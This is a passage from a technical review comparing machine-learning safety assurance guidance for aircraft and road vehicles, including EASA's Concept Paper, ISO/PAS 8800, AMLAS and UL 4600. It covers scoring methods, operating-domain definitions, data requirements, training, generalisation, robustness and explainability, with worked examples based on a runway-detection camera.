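Before the split, A and B each cover 55% of the list. Afterwards A covers 64% and B covers 48%, so a reviewer with a 50% threshold would now pass A and fail B. A gains because it is strong in the stage that the reviewer happened to describe in more detail. A committee with many data specialists could easily produce such a list without noticing.

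The tie was also misleading because the two documents have different gaps. A gives no guidance on verification, and B gives very little on requirements or data. Together, they cover at least 19 of the original 20 objectives. That is probably the most useful fact in the table for someone planning a project, but it can't be seen from either score.

If a review uses a threshold, one doubtful judgement by the reviewer can decide whether a document exceeds it. On a list of 20 objectives, for example, a document must cover eleven to exceed 50%, because ten is exactly half. If several documents are close to the threshold, a result such as "only three exceed 50%" could change with a single objective, so it is weak evidence of differences in quality.

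### Coverage, depth and relevance

A document can cover an objective in a single sentence. Under many counting rules, "The developer should ensure that the data are representative" would earn a point, and so would twenty pages on how to sample runways by region, season and time of day. Only the longer text would help an engineer who has to collect the pictures.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, encountered this difference when they applied EASA's guidance to ADIMA. This system measures the electrical behaviour of a component plugged into an aircraft's computer and uses a neural network to identify it. The researchers tested it on distinguishing LEDs of different colours. They showed compliance with EASA's development process and met key objectives, but concluded that the Concept Paper lacks detailed guidelines for satisfying its objectives, which a high coverage score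 would not have shown.

They also found that many of the objectives did not apply to ADIMA, which they attributed to "human-centric design". EASA wrote many of its objectives for systems that advise people or share work with them, whereas ADIMA identifies components automatically when the computer starts. A coverage score gives such objectives full weight. For the developer of a particular product, a document that covers 40% of a list could be more useful than one that covers 70%, if the 40% includes everything the product needs.

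The kind of document also affects the score. According to Chance and colleagues, the DEEL white paper defines high-level properties such as auditability and resilience. Depending on how strict the reviewer is, it would get anywhere from almost no points to a point for every property it discusses.

### Changes since 2022

The scores describe the seven documents as they stood in the spring of 2022, and several have since been revised or extended. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, the first issue of its Concept Paper, has 174 pages, and the second issue has 283. UL 4600 is now in its third edition. AMLAS covers supervised learning, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error.

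The common list used as the baseline has also changed. When SAE International and EUROCAE presented Draft 7 in August 2025, they called its count of objectives "a snapshot in time" that might change. Rescoring only the new editions would therefore not be enough to update the 2022 result. A reviewer would have to score the old and new editions against the same version of the list to separate the effect of better guidance from the effect of changes to the list.

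Small edits to a list can change how much of it a document covers. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network based in the UK, publishes *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, whose objectives are meant for any field. The third version (SCSC, 2022) dropped one objective that experience had shown to be unnecessary. It also reworded another that had assumed supervised learning by referring to "training, test and verification data". The new wording is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." The same document on reinforcement learning could fail to match the old wording but match the new one.

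### A fairer way to score

A reviewer can avoid most of these problems with some extra work, starting by writing down the counting rule before reading the documents. One workable rule is that a document covers an objective if it tells the developer to achieve the stated result or to carry out an activity that would plainly produce it. The rule includes activities because documents phrase their objectives differently. SCSC found that its own objectives describe outcomes, while those in AMLAS also describe activities, such as integrating the trained component into the target system. A reviewer who accepted only outcomes would reject much of AMLAS because of its wording.

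The rule also has to cover objectives that lie outside a document's purpose. The first five of the six stages of AMLAS contain 15 objectives. SCSC compared them with its own list and set five aside because they require an assurance argument, whose form SCSC deliberately leaves open. It found related objectives for the remaining ten. With AMLAS as the baseline, SCSC's list would therefore score 10 out of 10 (100%) if the five are excluded and 10 out of 15 (67%) if they are included. Either figure is defensible if the reviewer states which rule produced it.

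Next, two people should score every document separately and compare their answers objective by objective. Comparing totals is not enough. Suppose both raters credit document A with 11 of the 20 objectives. They agree on nine that A covers and seven that it does not, but each credits two that the other rejects. Both report 55%, yet they disagree on one objective in five. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for the matches that two raters would reach by chance:

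κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 16 out of 20 or 0.80. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the chance that two raters who each say "yes" 11 times out of 20 would agree if they answered at random. This is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so κ is about 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The raters should then discuss the four disputed objectives and record how they settled them, since disputes usually arise where the counting rule is unclear. At least one rater should have had no part in writing the baseline.

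To handle the one-sentence objective, the reviewer can give a full point where the document states a result that an assessor could check, and half a point where it only raises the topic. The comparison of AMLAS with SCSC's list contains a likely candidate for half a point. Under AMLAS, developers write requirements for the data. SCSC says that its document does not specifically focus on data requirements, but it points to an objective that the data suitably capture the required behaviour. The two are close, but a developer could meet SCSC's objective without writing separate data requirements.

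In the invented example, suppose all five of A's matches on data are only mentions. A's score is 55% if mentions count fully, 42.5% if they count half and 30% if they don't count. Half a point is arbitrary, so the reviewer should also publish the numbers of full and partial matches. Partial credit measures only how specific the text is, not whether the methods work.

A second baseline helps to test whether a ranking depends on how one committee divided the subject. SCSC's list is a good candidate because its objectives cover three levels, which are the computation, the architecture around it, and the platform, such as the whole car. One platform objective is "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined." Against this list, UL 4600 could earn credit for material on the whole vehicle that a list about model development would leave out. However, SCSC's list omits staff competence and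 most regulatory matters, and SCSC does not yet regard its objectives as "proven through use".

A reviewer can also build the list from the technology's weaknesses. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) does this for automated driving standards. It finds that ISO/PAS 8800 is the most comprehensive on risks specific to machine learning, and that UL 4600 identifies vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and none of the standards covers all the limitations. A list of weaknesses depends less on how any one industry divides its work, but standards get no credit for covering matters such as record keeping or change control.

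If two documents keep the same order on lists built in such different ways, the ranking is fairly reliable. If the order changes, the objectives that caused the change are more informative than either score. The reviewer should also run each comparison in both directions. SCSC did this with a Body of Knowledge from the York programme that wrote AMLAS. It found that the York text gives simulation its own heading, while SCSC covers it under several objectives. In the other direction, four of SCSC's objectives, on software and hardware, had no counterpart in the York text.

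Finally, the reviewer should report the results by stage. SCSC published no percentages for its comparison with the York Body of Knowledge, but the reviewer can count coverage from its tables, giving each element of the York text one point if SCSC found at least one related objective for it.

| Part of the York Body of Knowledge | Elements | Elements with a related SCSC objective | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
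| Defining the required behaviour | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Implementing the required behaviour | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| Understanding and controlling deviations | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Gaining approval for operation | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Total | 47 | 40 | 85% |

The 85% total does not show that six of the seven missing elements concern approval. SCSC left these out on purpose. It expects standard engineering processes to deal with laws and regulations, and it treats ethics as outside its scope. It has no separate item for the risks of deployment, but expects the evidence gathered under its own objectives to help in evaluating them. If the reviewer excludes everything out of scope, the total rises to 100%. SCSC also warns that meeting a matching objective may not produce enough evidence for the York element.

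Averaging the stage scores gives a single number, but one that depends on how the reviewer divides the stages. Splitting the data objectives doesn't change the averages, which are 55% for both A and B before and after the split, because each stage counts equally however many objectives it has. But if verification is divided into two stages, one for the trained model and one for the model on board, A's average falls to 44% and B's rises to 64%. It is safer to report the score for each stage and leave out the average. A developer can then see that A needs a companion document for verification, and that B needs one for requirements and data.

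## Comparing what the documents require of operating conditions and data

Two documents can both fully cover data and still require different work from the developer. EASA's Concept Paper, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS set out the first half of development in much the same order. The developer describes the operating conditions, turns the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, and then collects, labels, checks and splits the data. The table shows what each document requires at each step.

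| Subject | EASA Concept Paper | ISO/PAS 8800 | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Operational domain for the system, traced to a more detailed ODD for the constituent | Refined definition of the AI system's input space | Written description of the system's environment |
| Requirements for the model | Safety, security, functional, operational and interface requirements | Safety requirements with metrics and thresholds | Safety requirements only, always including performance and robustness |
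| Data collection | Sources that match the ODD, with a traceable origin | Dataset design and implementation, based on dataset requirements | Data that meet the data requirements, with a log of decisions |
| Labelling | Labels that meet written annotation requirements | Part of the dataset lifecycle | Labels that meet accuracy requirements |
| Completeness | Data that cover the ODD | A dataset safety property | Data that cover the stated kinds of variation |
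| Representativeness | Distribution similar to that in service | A dataset safety property | "Relevance" and "balance" instead of a single term |
| Independence | No shared data points, and some statistical independence | A dataset safety property | Verification data hidden from the developers |

ED-324 is still an unpublished draft, but *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) explains ED-324's approach to operating conditions and calls it a cornerstone of the coming guidance. UL 4600 deals with the safety case for a whole autonomous product, so evidence about one model's data would support only part of that case.

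Whether a document says "shall" or "should" does not reliably show how strict it is. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses "shall" for every required step, although nobody has to follow it. EASA uses "should" throughout, but it can write those provisions into the documents of a real certification project.

### Operating conditions for the vehicle and for the model

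Kaakai and colleagues credit the car industry with introducing the ODD, and EASA adapted its definition from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. For a car, the ODD describes where and when the whole vehicle may drive itself, for example on motorways, by day and in no more than light rain. Engineers then test the vehicle in scenarios within those limits, such as a lorry cutting in on a wet road.

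Aviation already had something similar in the flight envelope, which specifies the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work properly. Machine learning adds the need to carry such a description down to the data that engineers use to train a model. Kaakai and colleagues do this the way aviation engineers already divide up requirements. They start with the operational domain of the aircraft and allocate parts of it to the subsystem, the machine-learning constituent and finally the model, so that each has its own ODD.

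Each ODD lists parameters, the range of values allowed for each and, where it matters, a distribution showing how often the values occur. Some parameters describe the surroundings, such as temperature or image brightness. Others describe the aircraft, such as altitude or pitch angle, or its health, such as whether the function must continue after a sensor fails.

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a constituent used during take-off. Its ODD covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developer has too little take-off data from below sea level, so the model's own ODD starts at sea level. At an airport 500 feet below sea level, the constituent still has to respond safely, for instance by detecting that the model should not process the input.

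The specification in the example also contains a mistake. Its limit is Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that during take-off, so the developer must either exclude them or raise the limit, perhaps to Mach 0.5. Collecting more data within the original range would not reveal this problem.

EASA takes the same approach with its operational domain and constituent ODD. The developer must trace each ODD parameter to its counterpart in the operational domain, if it has one. A parameter's range in the ODD is often narrower than the system's range, because the model may perform well enough in only part of that range. Occasionally it is wider, because training on a wider range can improve performance. EASA doesn't prescribe a process for working this out, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers one. It derives the constituent's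 ODD from the concept of operations, the operational domain and a breakdown of the system's functions.

AMLAS has no separate ODD for the model. Developers describe the system's environment once, then write robustness requirements for the kinds of variation the model must handle, such as changes in lighting. This can produce much of the same information, but the method doesn't require developers to link each input parameter to a system-level condition.

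Road guidance has moved towards the aviation approach. The published preview of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2024), lists a section on refining the definition of the input space. In practice, though, car makers still describe their data largely in terms of the vehicle's surroundings. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists country, weather, lighting and type of road among the usual parameters for a driving data set, whereas EASA's examples for a camera include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

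Kaakai and colleagues argue that aviation can't simply adopt the road guidance because the two fields regulate products differently, aviation demands more stringent assurance, and aviation standards have to be compatible with aviation rules and established engineering practice. The same term can also mean different things in the two fields. In their paper, an "edge case" is an input with exactly one parameter at the limit of its valid range, which differs from the meaning in one of the automotive standards they cite. Two documents that both require tests of "edge cases" may therefore require different tests.

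### Visibility at both levels

Visibility is one example of what the extra level adds. A car maker might write "visibility of at least 200 metres" in the vehicle's ODD and then test how the car responds to a pedestrian in fog at that limit. The developer of the runway camera would similarly start with an operational domain that includes visibility of at least 5 kilometres and distances from the runway of up to 3 kilometres.

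The model doesn't receive visibility as an input, however. It receives an image in which haze has reduced the contrast between the runway and the grass. A standard approximation for this effect is

C = C₀ × 0.05^(d/V),

where C₀ is the contrast seen close up, d is the distance and V is the visibility. The 0.05 comes from a common definition of visibility as the distance at which haze has reduced contrast to 5% of its original value.

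Suppose C₀ is 0.5. At 3 kilometres, in visibility of 5 kilometres, the contrast in the image is about 0.08. If tests show that the model meets its requirements only when contrast is at least 0.10, its ODD has to exclude some conditions that the aircraft's operational domain includes. The model can be used only within about 2.7 kilometres when visibility is 5 kilometres, but over the full 3 kilometres once visibility exceeds about 5.6 kilometres. EASA expects an ODD to record this kind of dependency between allowed distance and visibility.

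The developer now has a gap to close between 2.7 and 3 kilometres in the haziest permitted conditions. The constituent could detect the low contrast and withhold its output, if the aircraft can do without it for those 300 metres. Otherwise the developer needs a better camera, a better model or a narrower operational domain.

An input-level range also covers problems that a weather report would not show. Low sun or water on the lens can reduce contrast below 0.10 even when visibility is 10 kilometres, and a monitor that checks only the reported visibility would accept the image.

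The road approach has its own advantage, because much of the danger on a road comes from what other people do. No range of contrast or other pixel values would adequately describe a child about to run out from behind a parked van. EASA also accepts that some parameters, especially for cameras, need to be described by their meaning, and that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. A car needs both numerical ranges and descriptions of meaning, and so does an aircraft that has to recognise people or vehicles on the ground.

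### From safety requirements to requirements for the model

AMLAS gives the clearest worked example of deriving a requirement for a model. At system level, an object detector must find pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The developer has to define "correct positions" for the model, and does so by requiring that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

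The developer then adds requirements for performance and robustness. For instance, the model must locate a feature to within 5 pixels and detect whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must meet both requirements across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose. These numbers are only illustrations, and an accuracy of 0.93 would not establish whether the car is safe, because seven misses in a hundred images matter much less if they are spread across different pedestrians than if they are consecutive images of the same one.

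Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. A model that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph makes the same number of errors as one that reads it as 70 mph, but the second error is more dangerous. AMLAS therefore ties performance requirements to the outputs that the system's safety assessment identifies as safety-related.

EASA's Concept Paper has a broader list of requirements than AMLAS, including information security, interfaces, data recording and the ability to detect inputs unlike the training data. AMLAS includes security or usability requirements only where they affect the safety of the model's output. A developer who moves from AMLAS to the Concept Paper will therefore have to add requirements, even if their safety requirements are complete.

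Both documents also require developers to pass information back up to those responsible for system safety. Under AMLAS, developers record hidden assumptions and report any new failure modes to the people responsible for the system's safety assessment. EASA requires the same for "derived" requirements, which arise during data and model work and may not trace back to any higher requirement. For example, if the developer of the runway camera finds that the model needs a minimum contrast of 0.10, the developer must tell the aircraft's safety engineers.

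ISO/PAS 8800 places more emphasis on the link between requirements and data. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers must link each AI safety requirement to its data set requirements in both directions. For example, a requirement to detect wheelchair users should be linked to a requirement for enough images of them. This restores some of the traceability that developers lose when training replaces hand-written code. These links don't extend to the model's weights, so they can show that the developer supplied suitable examples, but not that the model learned from them.

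EASA instead organises its data requirements by ODD parameter. It expects the developer to specify the accuracy, resolution, origin and other qualities of each type of data that represents a parameter. This works well for contrast or altitude, but less well for wheelchair users unless somebody has included them in the ODD. A car's safety analysis might identify them directly. AMLAS requires a report that justifies why the data requirements are sufficient to make possible a model that meets its safety requirements. That report could expose omissions under either approach, but it depends heavily on the experts who write it.

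### Collecting and labelling the data

All three documents expect the developer to collect data for the intended use rather than accept whatever is available. One AMLAS example requires driving images to come from sensors placed roughly where they will be on the vehicle, which rules out aerial views of the road. Another requires X-ray images for a British hospital system to represent the machines used in British hospitals. The equivalent for the runway camera would be images taken from the height and angle of an approaching aircraft.

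EASA is stricter than AMLAS about the history of the data. The developer has to trace every data set to its source, including the intermediate versions, and show that each operation on the data is reproducible. For open data or data from a supplier, the developer can choose a later point as the "origin" but must explain how others managed the data up to that point. Under AMLAS, developers log the decisions they make during collection, cleaning and augmentation. The log can show why somebody removed a batch of blurred images, but an EASA assessor would also want to be able to repeat the removal and get the same data set.

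EASA also includes timeliness, meaning confidence that the data apply to the period of intended use. AMLAS does not list timeliness among its four data properties (relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance), though an out-of-date image might fail on relevance. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with change through a maintenance stage in the data set's lifecycle. The difference matters when, for example, a runway has been repainted since the developer photographed it.

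Both EASA and AMLAS allow synthetic data. Under AMLAS, developers must add simulated or altered samples where real ones would be too dangerous, too expensive or impossible to collect, and must justify why the simulation is realistic enough. EASA prefers real data for the test set but accepts synthetic data for cases such as flight at or beyond the edge of the envelope. If a model imitates an existing high-fidelity simulation, all its test data may come from that simulation.

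EASA requires the developer to write, refine and review labelling requirements. If another company does the labelling, the developer must specify the quality required. AMLAS gives more guidance on what labelling requirements might contain. In one example, labellers record a pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the roadway. This rule works for people who are partly hidden, and it errs on the side of safety by recording how far a person extends towards the car's path.

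The labelling procedure can greatly change a model's measured performance. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled medical images. When the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels settled through adjudication, the same model made 30% fewer errors. A limit on the model's error rate therefore means little unless the developer also specifies who labels the data and how they resolve disagreements. EASA and AMLAS let the developer decide what label quality is acceptable, so two projects can satisfy the same objective with very different labels.

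### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is complete if it contains examples of all the relevant conditions. AMLAS illustrates this with a model that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. The developer divides the time of day into seven periods, the weather into seven types and the degree to which something hides the sign into eight levels. This gives

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

combinations. A systematic check might find no image of a 40 mph sign in light rain, early in the morning, with half of the sign hidden. If the developer added a fifth factor with only five values, the number of combinations would rise to 84,280.

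EASA suggests the same kind of grid as one way to check completeness, with the ODD parameters as its dimensions. Neither document sets a universal minimum number of examples for each cell. Under AMLAS, developers can leave cells empty if they explain why the gaps don't undermine the case for the model. Drawing on the MLEAP research project, EASA expects case-by-case assessment with several methods and considerable expert judgement. A claim of "complete" data depends on how finely the developer has divided the conditions. If the grid divides weather only into dry and wet, a lack of images in light rain might not show up as a gap.

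EASA's glossary defines a data set as representative when its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the actual inputs. Elsewhere, EASA asks for data sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)". This is confusing because a uniform sample would normally give every value equal weight, but the words in brackets suggest that EASA intends the glossary's meaning.

AMLAS separates relevance, which concerns how well the data match the intended setting, from balance, which concerns the number of samples in each class or condition. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. Better balance would also have made those data more representative, but when a condition is rare, balancing the data can make them less representative.

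Suppose 2% of the approaches that use the runway camera are flown in visibility of 5 to 7 kilometres, where the model misses the runway in 10% of images, compared with 1% in better visibility. The developer could build a test set of 10,000 images with the same mix of visibility conditions as the approaches, or with equal numbers from each condition.

| Visibility | Share of approaches | Images in proportion | Missed | Images in equal numbers | Missed |
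|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 km | 2% | 200 | 20 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Over 7 km | 98% | 9,800 | 98 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Total | 100% | 10,000 | 118 (1.2%) | 10,000 | 550 (5.5%) |

The same model appears to miss 1.2% of runways in one test and 5.5% in the other. The proportional set gives the better estimate for service as a whole, but its 200 haze images would be too few to examine the effects of rain, sun angle and runway type separately. The equal set shows performance in haze in much more detail.

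A developer who records the visibility for every image doesn't have to choose between the two. The equal set gives the error rate for each condition, and the developer can weight those rates by how often the conditions occur: 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.18%. Kaakai and colleagues include distributions in the ODD to provide these weights. A vehicle's ODD that specifies only "visibility of at least 5 kilometres" doesn't provide them.

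For ISO/PAS 8800, Abbaspour and colleagues list completeness, representativeness and independence among the safety properties of a data set. The documents therefore cover the same subjects, but an assessor who accepts evidence prepared under one of them has to ask which distribution the developer used.

### Independence of training and test data

For safety-related applications, EASA requires that the test set share no data points with the training or validation sets. It foresees relaxing this requirement for low-criticality functions, where some overlap might be acceptable. Its glossary describes independent data sets as having "a certain level of statistical independence" but does not specify the level.

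The addition matters for the runway camera because two video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. A developer could follow the rule on shared data points and still have the same landing in both sets. Keeping all the frames from a landing in one set is safer. If the system has to work at airports the developer never visited, all the data from each airport should also stay in one set.

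AMLAS also requires that developers not see information about the verification data, because they might adjust the model to pass those particular examples. A separate team collects these data, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail and emphasizing difficult conditions.

The two documents use different names for their data sets. "Development data" in AMLAS includes EASA's training and validation sets. AMLAS also has an "internal test" set, which developers can use repeatedly to compare candidate models, and a verification set for the final check. EASA's test set corresponds most closely to the AMLAS verification set. The internal test set lets developers find and correct weaknesses without using the data reserved for the final check.

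AMLAS is stricter than the Concept Paper about who may see the data, but its verification set may be less useful for estimating performance in service. A set that concentrates on fog, glare and unusual combinations will normally produce a higher error rate than ordinary use. A developer who wants to use the set for EASA's purposes would have to weight the results or add a representative sample.

### Whether road standards have caught up on data

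Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, found that automotive standards on AI safety took less account than general AI standards of how far a system's behaviour depends on data and of the system's whole lifecycle. The general standards were still in development.

Ullrich and colleagues concluded that safety assurance has to rely on data throughout a system's life, including checks that the assumptions behind the training data still hold. They note that car makers often take a general-purpose model that someone else has trained and train it further for a particular task. This changes the weights, so earlier proofs about the model no longer apply. Road conditions can also drift away from those in the training data after the car goes on sale.

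ISO/PAS 8800, published a few weeks after the survey appeared on 15 November 2024, covers most of the missing subject matter. It has about sixteen pages on data, and the longest part of its text on the data set lifecycle is about safety analysis of how the data could contribute to harm. Its lifecycle for the whole AI system continues after release, with a section on retraining, revalidating and reapproving a model. ISO drew on the general standards, taking definitions from ISO/IEC 22989 and adapting the framework of ISO/IEC TR 5469 to road vehicles.

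The ISO document is less specific about how much evidence is enough. ISO explains in the introduction that the range of applications and the pace of change make it impossible to set detailed requirements for every process or product, so the document concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm considered the guidance in existing standards high-level, so they developed a method for turning the document's data properties into measurable requirements.

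Aviation has much the same difficulty because EASA also leaves the choice of tools and processes largely to the developer. The finding that road standards lag behind on data now applies mainly when a car maker uses ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 without ISO/PAS 8800. A car maker who adds the newer document has guidance on the same main subjects as an aircraft developer, but with less detail about the ranges and distributions of the model's inputs.

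## Comparing what they require of training, testing and operation

Once the data is ready, the developer trains a model, tests it, installs it and monitors it in service. The guidance documents broadly agree on this order. They differ more in how much the developer has to prove at each step and in how the model may change once the product is in use.

The table's entries for ED-324 describe the process the joint committee has presented, because the draft's objectives may still change. Its entries for UL 4600 describe what the developer has to argue in the safety case.

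| Subject | EASA Concept Paper | ED-324 draft | ISO/PAS 8800 | AMLAS | UL 4600 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of training | Requirements set in advance, records, repeatability (LM-02, LM-03, LM-05, LM-07, LM-11) | Planned process for creating the model | Development measures; confidence in tools | Log of key decisions | Argument that training is acceptable | Agree on records; EASA adds repeatability |
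| Choice of model | Described and justified (LM-01, LM-02, LM-07) | Supervised models only | Chosen together with the surrounding architecture | Justified in the log | Open, if the argument holds | Differ on permitted types |
| Generalisation | Quantified bound, then a check (LM-04, LM-14) | Performance at set thresholds | Safety property | Results on hidden data | Evidence for the argument | EASA alone wants a bound |
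| Robustness | Small disturbances and adverse conditions (LM-12, LM-13) | Limits on unintended behaviour | Safety property | Explicit robustness requirements | Tolerance of varied data | Same aim, different tests |
| Explainability | Needs and methods for each audience (EXP-01 to EXP-03) | Human factors left out | Safety property where relevant | Only where linked to safety | Possible support for the argument | Differ |
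| Trained and installed model | Properties preserved, tests repeated (IMP-04 to IMP-11) | Second V of the process | Tests of the integrated system | Tests after integration | Evidence about the whole product | Agree on aim; EASA most detailed |
| Monitoring in service | Inputs, outputs, confidence, trends (EXP-04 to EXP-09, SA-02, SA-03) | Safe response outside the model's ODD | Field monitoring | Checks on assumptions | Safety performance indicators | Largely agree |
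| Updates | Objectives reapplied by type of change | No learning in service | Retraining, revalidation, reapproval | No learning in service | Updated safety case | Differ on learning in service |

### Training and the choice of model

Under LM-01 and LM-02, the developer describes the model's architecture and sets requirements for the training process before training starts. These cover the learning algorithm, how the weights get their starting values, the performance expected on each data set, and the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. EASA wants the developer to state how the loss function relates to the performance metrics, because training improves only what the loss function measures. If the runway camera's loss function counts wrongly classified pixels, an error in the grass adds as much to the loss as one at the runway's edge, so training could reduce the loss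 while the estimated position of the runway gets worse.

LM-07 concerns the model's complexity. A model that is too simple misses real patterns in the images, while one that is too complex fits accidental details of the training set. The developer may choose a simpler model with a somewhat higher error if it still meets the requirements, since simpler models are usually easier to train and explain, and may generalise better.

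LM-07 and LM-11 also require the developer to show that the training process is dependable. LM-11 calls for an analysis of what happens when some training images change, some labels are wrong or the weights start from different random values. Suppose five training runs produce models that miss 1.1%, 1.2%, 1.2%, 1.3% and 2.9% of runways. The developer can install the best one, and its test result may be sound, but the fifth run shows that the same process can produce a much worse model the next time the developer retrains.

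Under AMLAS, developers record and justify their main decisions, including the type of model, in a development log. They might record all five runs there, but AMLAS doesn't separately require them to explain the fifth. A developer moving from AMLAS to the Concept Paper will probably have to do this analysis from scratch. ISO/PAS 8800 puts more emphasis on how the model fits into the surrounding architecture.

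The guidance differs less on training tools. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on confidence in AI frameworks and software tools. Under LM-03, the developer states what credit the project takes from the training environment and qualifies the environment accordingly. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the preferred European approach as relying on that environment as little as possible and concentrating the evidence on the fixed model that goes on board. EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools used within aviation organisations, where a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

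EASA doesn't apply LM-02 to models bought from a supplier, since the buyer had no control over the training. The buyer can use the supplier's documents as evidence for LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11, but still has to prepare an independent test set and deactivate any functions the product doesn't need. If the buyer trains the model further for a new task, LM-01 to LM-15 all apply, which fits the warning by Ullrich and colleagues about retrained models in cars.

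### Generalisation

LM-04, the most distinctive objective in this half of the Concept Paper, requires the developer to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how far the error in operation may exceed the error measured during development. LM-14 then requires the developer to check those bounds against the test set.

The bound also serves as a margin in the safety assessment. Suppose the aircraft's safety engineers allow the runway camera to miss 2% of runways, and the developer can show, with the required confidence, that the error in service will be at most 0.5 percentage points above the measured error. The model must then miss no more than 1.5% of runways in development. If the margin is so large that no model can meet the resulting target, the developer can constrain the learning process to get a tighter bound or change the system around the model.

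EASA points out that a bound of this kind applies to the average error. The runway camera's average error over all approaches was 1.18%, or 1.68% with the margin added. This is within the limit, even though the camera missed 10% of runways in haze. The suggested remedy is to look for regions of the ODD where errors concentrate, then limit the model's use there or add protection elsewhere in the system.

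The other documents have no equivalent of LM-04. AMLAS relies on performance requirements and on verification data that the developers have not seen. ISO/PAS 8800 treats generalisation as a property to specify and test, and UL 4600 includes it in the argument about the product. SAE International and EUROCAE take a "performance-based approach", in which safety depends on performance at set thresholds and on how much error is acceptable.

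A good result on hidden data is therefore evidence for LM-09, which covers performance on the test set, but does not alone satisfy LM-04. The gap may be smaller in practice than the wording suggests, because EASA concedes that bounds for large neural networks are often too loose and, for now, accepts bounds derived from a large test set.

### Robustness

All the documents call for robust models, but they group the tests differently. EASA separates stability under small disturbances such as sensor noise (LM-12) from robustness in adverse conditions such as snow or fog (LM-13). The tests for LM-13 should also include inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial cases, meaning inputs that no requirement describes but that may still disrupt the model.

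In AMLAS, robustness includes expected variation, such as changes in lighting or in a pedestrian's pose. Under the Concept Paper, the developer would test much of this variation as ordinary performance within the ODD. An AMLAS report headed "robustness" may therefore contain little evidence for LM-13 and much more for LM-09. UL 4600 is closer to LM-13 on adversarial inputs, since it identifies them as a vulnerability.

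The Concept Paper also gives a measure of when testing is complete. Under LM-16, evaluation of the trained model should cover all pairs of ODD parameters. If the runway camera has five such parameters, each divided into four bands, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. Pairwise coverage requires only 160 combinations (ten pairs of parameters with 16 combinations each), and as few as 16 well-chosen test conditions can include them all.

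Testing conditions in pairs saves a great deal of work, but it can miss failures that need three conditions at once. The tests might include haze with low sun, haze with a wet lens, and low sun with a wet lens, but never all three together. AMLAS has no rule about pairs, but its separate verification team might test all three because the combination seems dangerous.

### Explainability, human factors and security

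EASA treats explainability as a separate subject. Under EXP-01, the developer lists the people other than end users who need to understand the system, such as engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. EXP-02 covers what each group needs, and EXP-03 covers the methods that will provide it.

One method for images is a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. A map for the runway camera might show that the network relies more on the approach lights in front of the runway than on the runway itself. An ordinary test set won't expose this if every airport in the data has such lights. Saliency maps can therefore reveal unintended behaviour that the developer did not know to test for.

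Explanations don't replace the other evidence. EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite because an explanation of an unreliable model has little value. It also accepts that the W-shaped process may not make a complex network transparent enough. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects additional safety measures when full insight isn't possible.

Pilots and controllers need a different kind of explanation, which the Concept Paper calls operational explainability. A pilot on approach can't study a saliency map but may need to know at once that the camera's estimate has become unreliable. EASA's human factors guidance therefore also covers how people and the system share work, how the interface presents information, and how people recover from errors. EASA told aviation authorities in September 2026 that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust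 a system's output too much or too little.

Under AMLAS, developers make interpretability a safety requirement only if they can link it to a safety outcome, although Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that it can be crucial to whether people accept a model. Under UL 4600, an explanation can support the safety case.

Much of this difference comes from the products the documents cover. The Concept Paper's second issue deals with systems that assist people or work with them, while a self-driving vehicle may have nobody on board who could act on an explanation. Applying UL 4600's approach to the runway camera would overlook the pilot, who could act on one.

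The first issue of ED-324 covers neither human factors nor information security. SAE International and EUROCAE have set up a subgroup for each. In August 2025 the human factors group had an approved charter and was planning to identify concerns through use cases, while the security group was still writing its charter. EUROCAE's target for a report on each subject is now the end of 2026. Both titles refer to an assessment of "concerns", so the reports will probably describe the gaps before anyone writes objectives to fill them. The committee's Statement of Concerns also described gaps first, and the standard that followed it is still a draft.

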